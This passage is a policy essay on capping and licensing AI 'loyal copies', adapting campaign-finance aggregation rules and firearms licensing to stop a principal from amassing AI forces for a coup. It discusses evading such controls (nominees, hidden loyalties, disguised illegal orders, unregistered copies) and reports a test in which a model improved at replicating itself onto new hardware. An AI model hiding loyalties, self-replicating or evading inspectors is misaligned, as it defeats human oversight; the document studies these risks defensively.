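*Buckley* had also upheld an overall limit, but the Court struck down its successor in *McCutcheon v. FEC* (2014). By then the only reason it accepted for restricting campaign money was preventing quid pro quo corruption or its appearance. The controlling opinion argued that if a permitted gift doesn't corrupt the first candidate, the same gift doesn't corrupt a tenth. The government replied that without an overall limit, donors could send extra money to a favourite candidate through other committees. The Court thought other rules already dealt with this. Under the *earmarking* rule, money a donor gives to a party but directs to a candidate counts as a gift to that candidate,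 and public donation records help investigators find violations.

At the 2025–26 limits, a donor could give $7,000 to each of a party's 435 House candidates, a total of just over $3 million.

*NRSC v. FEC*, decided on 30 June 2026, concerned spending by political parties in consultation with their candidates. Federal law had capped this spending at between $65,300 for most House candidates and about $32 million for a presidential candidate. The Supreme Court struck down the caps by six votes to three and overruled its 2001 decision. The majority said that contribution limits, the earmarking rule and disclosure together gave enough protection. It added that most states let parties coordinate freely with candidates for state office, and that no evidence had emerged of such coordination leading to corruption in those states.

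Kagan described how a donor could now get around the $7,000 limit:

1. A candidate forms a joint fundraising committee with the national party and the party's 50 state committees.
2. The donor writes one cheque for $551,300, made up of $7,000 for the candidate, $44,300 for the national party and $10,000 for each state committee.
3. The state committees pass their shares to the national party, sometimes on the same day. The law sets no limit on these transfers.
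4. The national party uses the money to pay the candidate's bills.

The candidate can benefit from almost 80 times the official limit, although every separate gift is legal. The majority answered that an agreement to direct the money would break the earmarking rule, and that without such an agreement the party can spend it on somebody else. Kagan replied that nobody needs an agreement, because the donor and the candidate both know what will happen. Hers is the more accurate description of fundraising. State parties have routinely sent such money on within a day or two, and nobody can be prosecuted for a shared expectation.

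A carelessly written cap on copies would allow the same thing. Suppose each of a party's 50 branches may hold 200 loyal copies, and branches may lend copies to headquarters. The party leader could then direct 10,000 copies while every branch stayed within its limit. To prevent this, borrowed copies would have to count toward the borrower's limit.

### One relationship or a person's total

After these cases, federal law mainly limits how much a donor can give to one candidate or committee, and does not cap the donor's total contributions or independent spending.

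The equivalent for loyal copies would be a limit on how many one principal may place in a single institution. A president allowed 1,000 copies in each of 20 ministries could have 20,000. A limit of 1,000 on the president's total would apply no matter where the copies worked.

*McCutcheon* makes sense if the only harm is to each recipient separately, but the argument from dependence is about harm that adds up. A president who replaces a tenth of the staff in one ministry still needs everyone else. If the president does the same in every ministry, and chooses to replace the people most likely to refuse, the government as a whole may lose much of its ability to resist. So the cap needs an overall limit, the kind the Court struck down.

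A limit per institution would still be useful for armed units, since a few hundred loyal guards in the capital might be dangerous even if the president had no other copies. A law could combine this with a limit per person, for example by allowing each person 1,000 copies in total and no more than 50 in any armed force.

It is unclear how far the three cases would restrict such a law in the United States. Writing campaign speeches is much closer to the spending that *Buckley* protected than guarding a door is, so a law that covered copies doing either job might need a separate rule for those that mainly produce speech. The majority in *NRSC v. FEC* also gave a lot of weight to the absence of corruption in the states. Nobody has carried out a coup with loyal copies, so a court that demanded a record of past abuse would probably strike down any cap.

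### Evidence from British and Brazilian elections

An overall cap on copies would resemble a spending limit more than a contribution limit, because it would restrict the total a person can use. Britain has limited candidates' spending since the 1880s. In *How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Elections?*, Fouirnaies (2020) collected data on the spending and spending limits of more than 70,000 House of Commons candidates from 1885 to 2019. Reforms to the formula for the limits affected only some constituencies, so Fouirnaies could compare them with the rest.

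Raising the limit made campaigns more expensive, mainly because candidates bought more advertising. Fewer people stood, and elections became less competitive. Sitting members gained a bigger advantage in money and votes, and Labour candidates lost the most.

Legal limits can't fully explain British campaign spending, because many candidates spend far less than the law allows. According to the research network CEPR, total campaign spending fell from as much as 20,000 average adult incomes in the 19th century to about 500 in recent years. Candidates spent an average of 75 per cent of their permitted amount between 1885 and 1911, but in recent years they have spent only about a third of it. Most principals might likewise stay far below a cap on copies, which would be acceptable if the cap still restricted the few who wanted an army of copies.

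Avis, Ferraz and colleagues (2022), in *Money and Politics*, studied a Brazilian reform that limited spending in mayoral elections. It offers a cleaner test because the limit jumped abruptly at a certain point in the formula, so otherwise similar municipalities had different limits. Where the limit was stricter, more candidates ran, candidates were less wealthy and relied less on their own money, and fewer mayors won re-election. Education and health did not improve significantly in the short run. Looser limits raised the top donor's share of a campaign's revenue by 13 percentage points.

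In both countries, tighter limits weakened incumbents. That is encouraging for a cap on copies, but all these candidates were competing in elections and expected to leave office if they lost. We can't tell from this evidence how a ruler prepared to use force would react to a cap.

Cammett, Novaes and Tuñón found in *Special Interest Trade-offs* that the Brazilian reform's stricter limits also had the side effect of helping Republicanos, a party with Evangelical backing. When money matters less, groups with a local presence and cheap ways to mobilise people have an advantage. A cap on loyal copies would likewise favour a ruler with a large human militia. This may be acceptable, because a human militia can refuse orders. The cap would also favour principals who can run faster copies, which is worse because it makes them no more dependent on people.

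### A founder with 56 allowances

Suppose the cap is 1,000 loyal copies per principal. A founder holds 1,000 in her own name. She also controls three companies and a foundation, has a spouse, and pays fifty people to hold copies for her. If the law treated all 56 people and organizations as separate principals, they could hold 56,000 copies between them. The law therefore needs an *aggregation rule* to determine which of those copies count as hers.

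Congress faced this difficulty with companies and trade unions, which could have multiplied their limits by setting up a committee in every subsidiary or local branch. It responded with what the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit (1987) calls "anti-proliferation rules". The FEC's *Affiliation and contribution limits* explains that committees share one limit if the same person or organisation established, financed, maintained or controlled them. Committees set up by a parent company and its subsidiaries share a limit automatically.

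For less obvious cases, the eCFR's *Contribution limitations for affiliated committees and political party committees; transfers* lists ten factors that the FEC considers. They include a controlling shareholding, the power to appoint officers, shared staff, significant funding, a role in founding the other organisation, and similar patterns of giving.

The founder's three companies would therefore share one limit. The foundation would share it too if she set it up, paid for it and chose its board. Giving up her own seat on the board wouldn't change this, because financing the foundation is enough. Starting more organisations wouldn't raise the limit either. The Washington Public Disclosure Commission's *Automatic Affiliation* gives the example of three people who set up a second PAC in the hope of giving twice as much, but the two PACs share one limit.

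But the federal rule only combines committees with each other, so the person who controls them keeps a separate limit for gifts in her own name. If a cap on copies followed the same rule, the founder could have 1,000 copies personally and another 1,000 for her companies and foundation. Washington State goes further in one situation. The Washington Public Disclosure Commission's *What is political committee affiliation?* says that if one person supplied all of a committee's money and has exclusive control over how it is distributed, the committee's gift counts as that person's. A cap on copies should adopt this idea but drop the words "all" and "exclusive", because otherwise the founder could avoid it by letting a friend pay for one copy.

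The spouse is a harder case. According to Petersen, Bayes and colleagues in *FEC Releases Increased Contribution Limits for the 2025-2026 Election Cycle*, couples can make joint contributions, and each spouse has a separate limit even if only one has an income. The same rule for copies would let the founder double her allowance by marrying. But counting every relative's copies as hers would be unfair, for instance, to a spouse who runs a law practice and has never taken orders from her.

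The FEC's rules for political parties contain a useful compromise. The FEC presumes that a state party and its local committees are one giver, but a local committee can overcome the presumption if it has received no money from other parts of the party and does not coordinate its gifts with them. The founder's spouse could likewise keep a separate allowance by showing that the founder neither paid for the copies nor directs them.

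Campaign law would call the fifty nominees straw donors. Under the United States Code's *Contributions in name of another prohibited* (2014), nobody may give in another person's name, knowingly let their own name be used this way, or knowingly accept such a gift. The FEC's *Contributions in the Name of Another are Strictly Prohibited* (2014) warns of large civil penalties and jail. It describes companies that repaid employees for their donations, or paid them bonuses with instructions to donate the money. By this standard, all 50,000 of the nominees' copies count as the founder's, and both she and the nominees have broken the law.

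| Holder | Copies | If the law copied the federal rules | If the law counted by payment and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 1,000 | Has her own limit | The founder's |
| Three companies | 3,000 | Share one limit with the foundation | The founder's |
| Foundation | 1,000 | Shares one limit with the companies | The founder's |
| Spouse | 1,000 | Has a separate limit | The founder's, unless the spouse is independent |
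| Fifty nominees | 50,000 | Illegal | The founder's, and illegal |
| **Legal total** | | **3,000** | **1,000, or 2,000 with an independent spouse** |

It is easier to ban straw donors than to find them. In a case described by the FEC, a donor allegedly used other people's names to give $50,000 to a Senate campaign in the 2009–10 election cycle, when the limit was $2,400 per election. He would have needed at least 21 names to fit that sum within the limit for a single election. The FEC began looking into it after receiving a complaint in June 2014 that named some of the straw donors.

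Copies may be easier to trace than money in one respect, because a loyal copy has to recognise its principal somehow, while a dollar bears no sign of who first supplied it. Testers could take a few copies from each nominee and set the nominee's wishes against the founder's. Copies that sided with the founder would reveal her as their principal. A careful founder might hide the loyalty or tell the copies to obey the nominees until further notice, so investigators would still have to trace the payments.

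### Billionaires' speech and the freedom to copy oneself

Bostrom and Shulman think that the rights to freedom of reproduction, speech and thought would need to be adapted for AIs with superhuman abilities in those areas. They compare this to campaign-finance laws, which may restrict the speech of billionaires and corporations.

The comparison with campaign finance seems to rest on scale. A society can give everyone the freedom to have children partly because nobody can have a million of them. An AI that can copy itself has no such limit. Similarly, a billionaire can buy far more political advertising than an ordinary voter. In both cases, the law can keep the freedom but limit how much of it anyone may use.

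The analogy suits Britain better than the United States, where, under *Buckley*, billionaires can spend as much as they like on their own political messages. Bostrom and Shulman are also discussing an AI's freedom to reproduce, whereas a cap on loyal copies would limit a principal's power to have copies made. An upload who copies herself to work on her own projects is exercising both, but a firm that starts a thousand copies of a purchasing agent can't claim to be exercising the agent's freedom to reproduce.

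Bostrom and Shulman also warn that social institutions that assume weak coordination, "such as campaign finance laws", may need revision. They don't spell out why, but an example shows the difficulty. A thousand human donors could together give a candidate $3.5 million for one election, but somebody would have to find and persuade them. They would disagree about candidates, and some would leave the giving to others. A thousand copies of a mind that wanted that candidate to win would have none of these problems. If the law gave each copy the rights of a donor, each could separately decide to give $3,500, and there would be no instructions or repayments for an investigator to find.

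Aggregation rules mostly depend on money or control passing from one party to another, so they would not cover this case. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies may have collective rights and responsibilities. Following that idea, all copies of one file could share one allowance, as a company's committees do. But somebody could train two unrelated minds to want the same thing. The FEC's factor about similar patterns of giving comes closest to covering that, but it would also cover people who honestly agree with each other.

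### Money is given away, but a copy keeps working

A donor who gives a candidate $3,500 loses control of the money, and the candidate may still disappoint the donor after the election. A loyal copy stays with its principal and keeps working, so a limit on copies has to work differently from a limit on donations.

The most obvious change is that a cap on copies has to apply to the number running at any moment. Contribution limits reset with each election or each year, which does little harm because campaigns use the money up. But if a law let a principal start 1,000 new loyal copies every year, the principal could have 10,000 running after ten years.

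The remedies don't transfer well either. A campaign that discovers an illegal donation must refund it to the original source or pay the money to the US Treasury. Refunding the nominees' 50,000 copies would mean handing them to the founder. Giving them to the government would leave it with copies loyal to her. Somebody could shut down or retrain the copies, but either would need a strong justification if they have moral status.

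Campaign-finance law can also work when it is slow, because a penalty that arrives years after an election can still discourage the next donor. But a principal who used nominees to assemble an armed force might, within four years, take over the court that would have imposed the penalty. A regulator would therefore need to know, before any loyal copies were started, who was paying for them and whom they would obey.

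## Licences for making and keeping loyal copies: the firearms model

For a regulator to know about loyal copies before anyone starts them, principals have to ask permission. US firearms law requires permission at several points, and researchers have argued for decades about how well these requirements work.

### Four tools of US firearms law

Since 1968, anyone in the business of selling guns has needed a federal *dealer's licence*. Dealers check each buyer's background, record every sale and open their records to federal inspectors. When police find a gun at a crime scene, the manufacturer can tell them where it was shipped, and the dealer can look up the first buyer.

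Only some states require customers to have a *buyer's permit*. The buyer applies to the police or another authority before going to the shop.

A *purchase limit* restricts how many guns one person may buy in a given period, usually one handgun in 30 days. It does not cap the total, so a person could buy about 120 handguns over ten years. The *Gun Policy Expert-Opinion Tool* from RAND, a US research organisation, describes a version in which sellers report every sale to a state agency. The agency flags anyone who has bought more than one handgun in 30 days, and it destroys the sales records after 60 days. The agency could stop a bulk purchase but would not know how many guns anyone owned.

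The *machine-gun register* lists the weapons themselves. Federal law has required owners to register machine guns since 1934, and in May 1986 Congress closed the register to new civilian weapons. Civilians can still trade the roughly 175,000 guns already on it. Because that number can't grow, a registered rifle can cost tens of thousands of dollars. Police forces and the military can still acquire new machine guns.

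| Tool | Who is bound | What it restricts | Equivalent for loyal copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealer's licence | Sellers | Who may supply guns | A licence to make loyal copies |
| Buyer's permit | Buyers | Who may obtain guns | A licence to keep loyal copies |
| Purchase limit | Buyers | How fast a collection grows | A limit on new copies per month |
| Closed register | Civilian owners | The total in civilian hands | A fixed stock of the most dangerous copies |

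A closed register would be a poor fit for loyal copies. It would give a permanent advantage to whoever had copies on the closing date, and if places were for sale, the richest principals would buy them. It would also exempt the government, the principal with the most to gain from replacing people who can refuse.

A limit on new copies per month is more promising, because it would give other people time to react. With enough hardware, a principal could go from 1,000 copies to a million in a day. If the limit were 100 new copies a month, the same principal would have 2,200 after a year. The limit would have to count net growth, or it would prevent principals from replacing old copies with new ones.

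Firearms law also regulates lawful products that people can convert into unlawful ones. The California Department of Justice's *New and Amended Firearms/Weapons Laws* (2026) describes a ban on dealers selling certain semi-automatic pistols that a buyer could turn into machine guns with a small part and household tools. A first violation carries a fine of up to $1,000. A second can bring a $5,000 fine and the loss of the dealer's licence. A third is a crime, and the dealer always loses the licence.

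The equivalent product would be an ordinary assistant that a user could retrain to be loyal. Any model whose files are public may fit that description, so a similar ban would remove much useful software from sale. California's rules on computer code for making guns are a better precedent. They apply to people who unlawfully distribute the code to unlicensed makers, and they presume a violation by anyone who runs a website that offers the code and encourages visitors to use it. A law on loyalty could likewise leave general-purpose models alone and target people who distribute ready-made methods for making them loyal.

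### Permit laws in Connecticut and Missouri

In 1995, Connecticut began requiring handgun buyers to get a permit, which involved passing a background check and taking a safety course. Rudolph, Stuart and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Connecticut's Permit-to-Purchase Handgun Law and Homicides*, compared the state with a "synthetic" Connecticut, a weighted mix of other states with similar trends before the law. Over the next ten years, Connecticut had about 40 per cent fewer gun homicides than the mix predicted. Other homicides showed no such difference, which makes it less likely that violence was falling for unrelated reasons.

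In 2007, Missouri repealed a law that required handgun buyers to get a permit from the sheriff. In *Effects of the Repeal of Missouri's Handgun Purchaser Licensing Law on Homicides* (2014), Webster, Crifasi and Vernick compared the state with the rest of the country up to 2010 and estimated that the repeal added about 1.1 gun homicides per 100,000 people each year, an increase of 23 per cent.

McCourt, Crifasi and colleagues (2020) re-examined both states using data up to 2017. They estimated a 28 per cent fall in gun homicides in Connecticut and a 47 per cent rise in Missouri. They found no comparable fall in Maryland or Pennsylvania, which had extended background checks at the point of sale without requiring a permit.

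The size of these effects is open to dispute. Rhode Island makes up most of the synthetic Connecticut, and in a state that small, a few dozen deaths can change the homicide rate a lot. Missouri widened its self-defence law in the same year it dropped the permit, so the two effects are hard to separate. Daniel Webster is also an author of all three papers, so they aren't three independent checks.

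RAND (2026) published the last planned edition of its review of gun research in January. The review covers 207 studies, up from 67 in the first edition, and RAND is more confident than before that permit laws may reduce homicides. RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) had reported limited evidence that these laws reduce adult suicides. RAND applies a high standard of evidence. The Trace (2024), a news site that covers gun violence, notes that RAND calls the evidence inconclusive for most combinations of a policy and an outcome.

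Gun permits probably save lives, and they probably do so by keeping guns from people with criminal records and by forcing a *straw buyer*, who buys for someone else, to deal with an official. But the most dangerous applicants for loyal copies would be heads of government and heads of AI companies, most of whom would pass a background check. Preventing a quarter of cases, which is a great success for a gun permit that reduces killings, would be a failure for a licence meant to stop coups. These studies therefore support requiring permission before the copies are made, but they give little reason to rely on vetting the applicant.

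### Monthly limits from Virginia to California

Virginia limited buyers to one handgun a month in July 1993, because traffickers were buying guns there in bulk and reselling them in north-eastern cities. Weil and Knox (1996), in *Effects of Limiting Handgun Purchases on Interstate Transfer of Firearms*, used federal tracing records to study guns that police had recovered in the north-east and that were traced to dealers in the south-east. Virginia dealers had sold 35 per cent of the guns bought before the law and 16 per cent of those bought after it.

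The limit evidently made Virginia a worse place to buy guns in bulk. It is harder to say whether it reduced trafficking, because Virginia's share would also have fallen if traffickers had moved to Georgia, and because police don't trace every gun they recover. Virginia repealed the limit in 2012 and brought it back in 2020.

Displacement would be a bigger problem with loyal copies than with guns. A trafficker who switches to buying in another state still has to drive the guns north, whereas a principal can rent computers abroad and direct the copies from home. A limit would have to apply to the principal, wherever the copies run.

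American courts have become less willing to uphold monthly limits on gun purchases. In the most important decision, *Nguyen v. Bonta* (2025), a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel unanimously struck down California's limit of one gun purchase every 30 days. The state had introduced the limit for concealable handguns in 1999 to stop straw buyers, and by 2024 it covered all firearms.

The judges reasoned that the Second Amendment protects a right to "Arms", in the plural, and that a right to own several guns includes a right to buy them. They doubted that anyone would let a government restrict citizens to one protest a month. California also had to show that its law resembled historical ones. The closest match was a colonial Virginia rule against carrying more than one gun and ten charges of powder near Native towns, but it restricted carrying rather than buying.

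The court called having to qualify for a licence a "different (and lesser) burden" than a 30-day ban with no exception for law-abiding buyers. One of the judges, John Owens, added that the country's legal tradition might support other restrictions on bulk and straw purchases.

The decision took effect on 14 August 2025 after California chose not to ask for a rehearing, according to the Firearms Policy Coalition (2025), one of the groups that brought the case. Andrew Willinger of Duke University pointed out in Reason (2025) that the ruling still allowed licensing of buyers and possibly a higher limit. California chose a higher limit, and since 1 April 2026 it has restricted buyers to three guns in 30 days. The Office of Assemblymember Marc Berman (2025), who wrote the bill, describes the rule as a measure against trafficking.

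Other limits face legal challenges. In November 2025, the NRA (2025), a gun-rights group, joined a lawsuit against New Jersey, where each permit covers one handgun and a buyer may get only one handgun every 30 days. Bloomberg Government's *California Cities Challenged Over One-Gun-a-Month Purchase Rules* (2026) reports a suit in June against similar limits in Los Angeles and Inglewood.

No constitution mentions a right to loyal copies. But the Ninth Circuit noted that "Arms" includes weapons and instruments of defence other than firearms, so an owner of robot bodyguards might argue that a cap on them was unconstitutional. In the United States, a licence with clear conditions would probably be easier to defend in court than a numerical cap alone.

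### From the application to the permitted number

Nobody appears to have published a complete licensing scheme for loyal copies, but most of its parts could come from firearms law and the proposals for AI agents. The scheme would have two licences, one for the *maker*, who engineers the loyalty, and one for the *keeper*, the principal whom the copies serve. Like a gun dealer, the maker could supply only licensed keepers and would have to record every template and who received it.

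Suppose a newspaper owner has received death threats. She wants 10 robot bodyguards and 30 copies to screen her messages and protect her network. She wants all 40 to stay loyal to her personally, even if the newspaper's board dismisses her.

**Applicant and purpose.** A person who wants loyal copies applies in her own name, states what each group of copies will do, and lists the companies and relatives whose copies would count as hers. The regulator can later compare the stated purpose with what the copies are doing. For example, if copies licensed as bodyguards turn up outside a boardroom, she has gone beyond her licence.

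**Declared principal.** The application names the person the copies will obey and anyone who can overrule her, such as a court. It must also name a successor in case she dies or becomes incapacitated. Otherwise, the copies might go on following her last instructions, or obey whoever had her passwords.

The maker submits the template, and testers check whether the copies would obey her against the law or a court order. One test can cover all the copies from an unchanged template, so testing is much cheaper than vetting 40 human guards. An AI company that makes loyal copies for its own chief executive would be both maker and keeper, so someone outside the company should test the template.

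**Permitted number.** The regulator decides how many copies to allow based on their purpose. If an applicant wants ten robots to guard four posts around the clock, and each robot has to recharge for a third of the day, six are enough if the shifts are arranged well, so she would have to justify the other four. The licence should also limit the copies' total working time, because she could otherwise get round the limit on numbers by running them faster. Both limits have to fit within any general cap on what one person may hold.

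### A register entry for each copy

The register that Blycha and colleagues proposed in November 2026 would let the regulator enforce that number, provided the regulator, not the agent's owner, wrote it into the replication policy. If the newspaper owner tried to start a forty-first copy, the software would block it.

Each registered copy gets a digital credential derived from the one held by the agent that created it. The credential expires, and it can't grant wider powers than the creator had. An agent also can't approve the doubtful cases that its own copies refer upwards. This rule matters for copies that share a loyalty, because they would probably approve whatever their siblings asked.

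Blycha and colleagues want each copy registered when it is made, because nobody can say afterwards who authorised what an agent did before it was registered. In the Anthropic test they cite, each generation of the spreading model left notes for the next. The model's success rate at getting itself running on new hardware rose from 45 per cent to between 61 and 84 per cent in later generations. An inspector who missed one unregistered copy might therefore have many more to find a week later.

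The public part of their register leaves out names for privacy. A cap on loyal copies would require changing this. The public might not need to know that the newspaper owner has bodyguards, but the registrar has to see her name to add up everything she controls.

A bodyguard may never need to buy anything, so banks and suppliers could not stop it by refusing to deal with it. For robots, Blycha and colleagues propose a dedicated chip that holds the credential and can stop the machine even when the machine is offline. They acknowledge that the chip would not keep an intruder from using the robot's processor, and that devices without the chip would be unprotected. A licensing law would have to make the chip compulsory for armed robots and require checks that nobody had removed it.

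### The inspector that forgets

Searching the newspaper owner's computers would normally expose her confidential sources. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector that would avoid this by forgetting everything except its verdict. Its source code could be public, so anyone could check how it works.

For a licence, an inspection might run like this:

1. The registrar picks a time at random and takes a sealed snapshot of the machines.
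2. The owner and the regulator each confirm that the inspector is running the published code.
3. The inspector counts the copies, compares them with the tested template and the register, and checks their recent work against the stated purpose.
4. It gives one of a few fixed answers, such as "no breach", "too many copies" or "altered loyalty", and forgets everything else.

Unlike a human inspector, a software inspector can be made to forget a source's name. But then it can't explain what it saw, which makes it hard for the owner to contest a bad result. The sealed snapshot would help, since a court could run a fresh inspector on exactly the same evidence, with different code if the owner suspected a fault.

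The fixed answers don't fully protect privacy if the regulator can choose the questions. Twenty yes-or-no questions are enough to pick one name out of a million, so an official could soon identify the source by asking whether their surname began with a letter from A to M, then narrowing the range with each question. The law should therefore fix the questions as well as the answers.

Checking every copy's stored model against the template is quick. Reading through each copy's memories and instructions takes longer, so a regulator might do that only for a sample. Suppose a principal has 1,000 loyal copies and has secretly given 20 of them illegal orders. An inspector who examines 50 at random has about a 65 per cent chance of including at least one of the 20. Examining about 140 raises the chance to 95 per cent. These figures optimistically assume that the inspector always recognises a bad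 copy, but an illegal order can look like a harmless phrase. Bostrom and Shulman also warn that cryptography may make some things easier to hide.

A hidden loyalty in the inspector itself, whether to the regulator or to the company that built it, would be disastrous because the inspector has access to everybody's machines. For AIs that enforce treaties, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less expert party should design the system and the more expert party should check it. This prevents the experts from building in something that the other side can't detect. Here, the regulator would write the inspector and the AI companies would check it. The idea fails if the regulator can't write a good enough inspector, which may well be the case for a government that pays much less than the AI companies.

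### Renewal and revocation

A federal gun dealer's licence lasts three years, which is too long for loyal copies because better software keeps increasing the work that a permitted number of copies can do. A one-year licence would be safer, with an early review whenever the maker changes the template or the copies get a new job. At renewal, testers should examine some of the copies that have been running longest, since their values have had the most time to drift.

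Grounds for revoking the licence might include hiding copies, obstructing an inspection or using the copies for an undeclared purpose. In the design by Blycha and colleagues, revoking one agent's credential also invalidates the credentials of every agent below it, so the regulator doesn't have to find them one by one. The system records when the authority legally ended and when the agent stopped, which shows how long the copies kept acting without permission. A device that is out of contact loses its authority when its existing permission runs out.

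Stopping loyal copies immediately would sometimes be dangerous. If the newspaper owner's guards shut down in the middle of an attack, she could die because of a paperwork offence. Blycha and colleagues would let the system narrow an agent's powers when stopping it completely would cause serious loss. The regulator could first block new copies, then confine the guards to her house, and switch them off once human guards had arrived.

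These measures do not force a determined principal to comply. A copy that has lost its credential can still run on hardware without the special chip, and if it is loyal enough, it will keep working for a principal who has lost the licence. The regulator then needs police who are stronger than the copies. Registration helps mainly by revealing a build-up of copies while the police are still stronger.

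### Copies that lose their principal

When a gun owner loses a permit, the police can lock the guns in a cupboard. But if loyal copies have moral status, withdrawing the licence to keep them punishes minds that may have done nothing wrong and didn't choose to be loyal.

A copy engineered to love one person may be miserable serving another, or may secretly go on serving the first, even though finding it a new principal looks like the kindest option. Retraining could remove the old loyalty, but this would change what the copy cares about most. Asking an earlier saved state to approve the change wouldn't help if that state was just as loyal.

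Storage is usually the best option. The regulator pauses each copy and saves its full state, including its memories, so that somebody can restart it when doing so is safe. Bostrom and Shulman similarly recommend saving early AI systems that society has to restrict for its own safety, so that society can deal with the danger now and compensate the systems later. They think the case for compensation is strongest once the need for intense safety measures has passed. They also think that a mind can survive a move from one computer to another, and that moving it need not be wrong if it consents.

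The regulator should store all 40 copies, not just the template. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program contain twice as much conscious experience as one, so on their view each copy's experiences count separately. After a year of work, each copy also has its own memories, which the template lacks.

Anyone who steals the files of stored copies could still restart them as an army. The regulator could encrypt the files and divide the key between, for example, a court and a welfare agency, so that neither could restart the copies alone. Bostrom and Shulman think that digital minds may need something like the services that protect children from abuse. Such an agency could also speak for the copies when a court considers revoking a licence. The principal should pay for storage in advance, as a condition of the licence, because a bankrupt or imprisoned principal won't pay later.

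Keeping a million copies paused in storage for ever would be hard to distinguish from killing them. A law should set a date for reviewing each case, and the regulator should consider the cost before it licenses large numbers of copies.

### How the United States licenses frontier AI in 2026

Governments have not licensed loyalty, but the United States has come close to licensing the most capable AI models. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme to give the government access to new models before release. According to Blycha and colleagues, the order's section on the scheme states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

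The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that licensing is what followed. The think tank, which is critical of the administration, gives this sequence of events:

- On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Anthropic had announced in April that Mythos had exceptional hacking abilities.
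- On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It had planned an open launch but limited the release at the government's request.
- On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.
- In early August, the administration reportedly completed its framework for such models and declined to publish it.

The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that the president now decides which models come out, when, and who gets them early, without a statute or public rules. That description seems fair. OpenAI was formally free to refuse, but it had just seen what happened to a competitor.

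The two companies also published their own proposals in June. Khan (2026) analyses OpenAI's line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. OpenAI would require developers to let a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluate a model before release. But the centre could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. Companies would also hire outside auditors every year, and federal law would override state laws on the same risks.

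Anthropic's proposal, published eight days later, is stricter. Khan compares it to the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of aircraft, because the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that failed its tests. Only Anthropic's version resembles a firearms licence, which the state refuses to applicants who fail its checks.

Both proposals focus on what a model can do. The risks OpenAI lists include cyber attacks, biological and other weapons, loss of control and AI that improves itself. A model could pass tests for all of these and still put a president's wishes above the law. Evaluation before release would also come too early to count copies, since a developer releases a model once and customers may then run it millions of times. A licence for loyal copies would therefore have to apply when a principal puts them to work.

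### Capture by the largest companies

The companies with the most loyal copies would have the strongest reason to influence the licensing authority, and the most expertise to offer it. Khan sees this risk in OpenAI's proposal because the federal centre would develop its methods with the companies it measures, and an agency that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party. Khan also describes audits and evaluations as a tollbooth for start-ups that want to compete at the frontier. Whether such rules protect the incumbents depends on who has to comply and who pays, and OpenAI doesn't specify either.

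Licence holders can acquire a stake in keeping others out, as the machine-gun register shows. Someone who owns a registered gun worth $30,000 would lose most of that value if Congress reopened the register. Early holders of licences for loyal copies could likewise lobby against issuing new ones. This would be worse than ordinary regulatory capture, because if fewer principals have loyal copies, there are fewer rivals to resist a coup.

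One reply is to give the authority less discretion. In the 2022 *Bruen* decision, the US Supreme Court struck down a New York rule that allowed people to carry a handgun in public only if they could show a special need. States can still require a licence, but they must issue it to anyone who meets objective conditions. If licences for loyal copies worked the same way, an incumbent would gain less by befriending officials, but the authority could no longer refuse an applicant who met the conditions and seemed to have sinister plans. That risk is acceptable for a dozen bodyguards but not for a thousand armed robots, so large or armed holdings should also require a public hearing.

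The authority could also do its own testing. Khan notes that because there are only about five frontier companies, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private auditors. Small holders could be exempt from most of the paperwork, and fees could rise with the number of copies.

These measures would reduce regulatory capture but not end it, because the authority would still depend on the companies for technical knowledge. A private firm might even control access to the register. Blycha and colleagues want the registrar to be independent of every AI company and to owe duties to a court or regulator, but a single firm, Nooriam, currently owns the technical standards behind their register. They suggest that an independent standards body could take over those standards.

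### A licensing authority that wants loyal copies itself

A ruler who controlled the licensing authority could approve loyal copies for allies and refuse them to everyone else. The Center for American Progress describes a similar risk today. Because the US framework is secret, the administration could make the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic one, a "trusted partner" with early access to the best models before an election.

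A licensing system could even make a coup easier. The ruler could use the register to find every rival's copies, then revoke their licences to have them switched off. The newspaper owner could lose her bodyguards the day after publishing an unwelcome story. American gun owners have long feared registers for similar reasons. The 1986 law that closed the machine-gun register also barred the federal government from creating a national register of ordinary firearms.

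Destroying the records quickly, as in RAND's description of a monthly limit, would reduce this danger, but then nobody could enforce a cap on the total. It would be better to divide the powers. The registrar could hold the names, a separate body could do the testing, and a licence could end only if a court agreed. Blycha and colleagues describe a technical way to do this, in which an act goes ahead only when two or more people each supply part of a credential. If revocation needed one part from the regulator and another from a judge, the ruler would have to control both. In an emergency, the regulator alone could suspend a licence for a few days, as long as the suspension lapsed unless a judge approved it.

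The Center for American Progress wants similar checks on any power to restrict AI models, including compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and a possible override by Congress. Disclosure is the most useful of these for loyal copies. If the authority had to publish how many copies it had licensed to each public body and party, the opposition could see an imbalance before it became decisive.

The ruler might also skip the licence. Firearms law is a bad model here, because the machine-gun ban has always exempted the state. A law on loyal copies should require government departments to apply like anybody else, to a body that the head of government can't dismiss. Even so, a government that already had enough armed loyal copies could ignore the judge, the registrar and the inspector who enforce the licences.

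## Limits on states

Nobody inside a country outranks a government that controls the armed forces, so any limits on it have to come from rivals, either other branches of the same state or other states.

### Dividing control at home

Bostrom and Shulman's principle that several groups should jointly control AI forces doesn't specify how to divide those forces among the groups. Suppose a country has 10,000 armed copies of a loyal digital mind, all under the president. A court that rules against the president has nobody to carry out its order. The United States has a mild version of this problem, because the marshals who enforce federal court orders work for the Justice Department, which is under the president.

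The law could instead give 4,000 copies to the president, 3,000 to regional governments, 2,000 to parliament and 1,000 to the courts. The president would face 6,000 opposing copies only if all the others acted together, and the president and the regions together could overpower the rest. Any serious quarrel between branches could also become a civil war. Requiring several branches to approve every order would avoid rival armies, but it would give each branch a veto over the country's defence.

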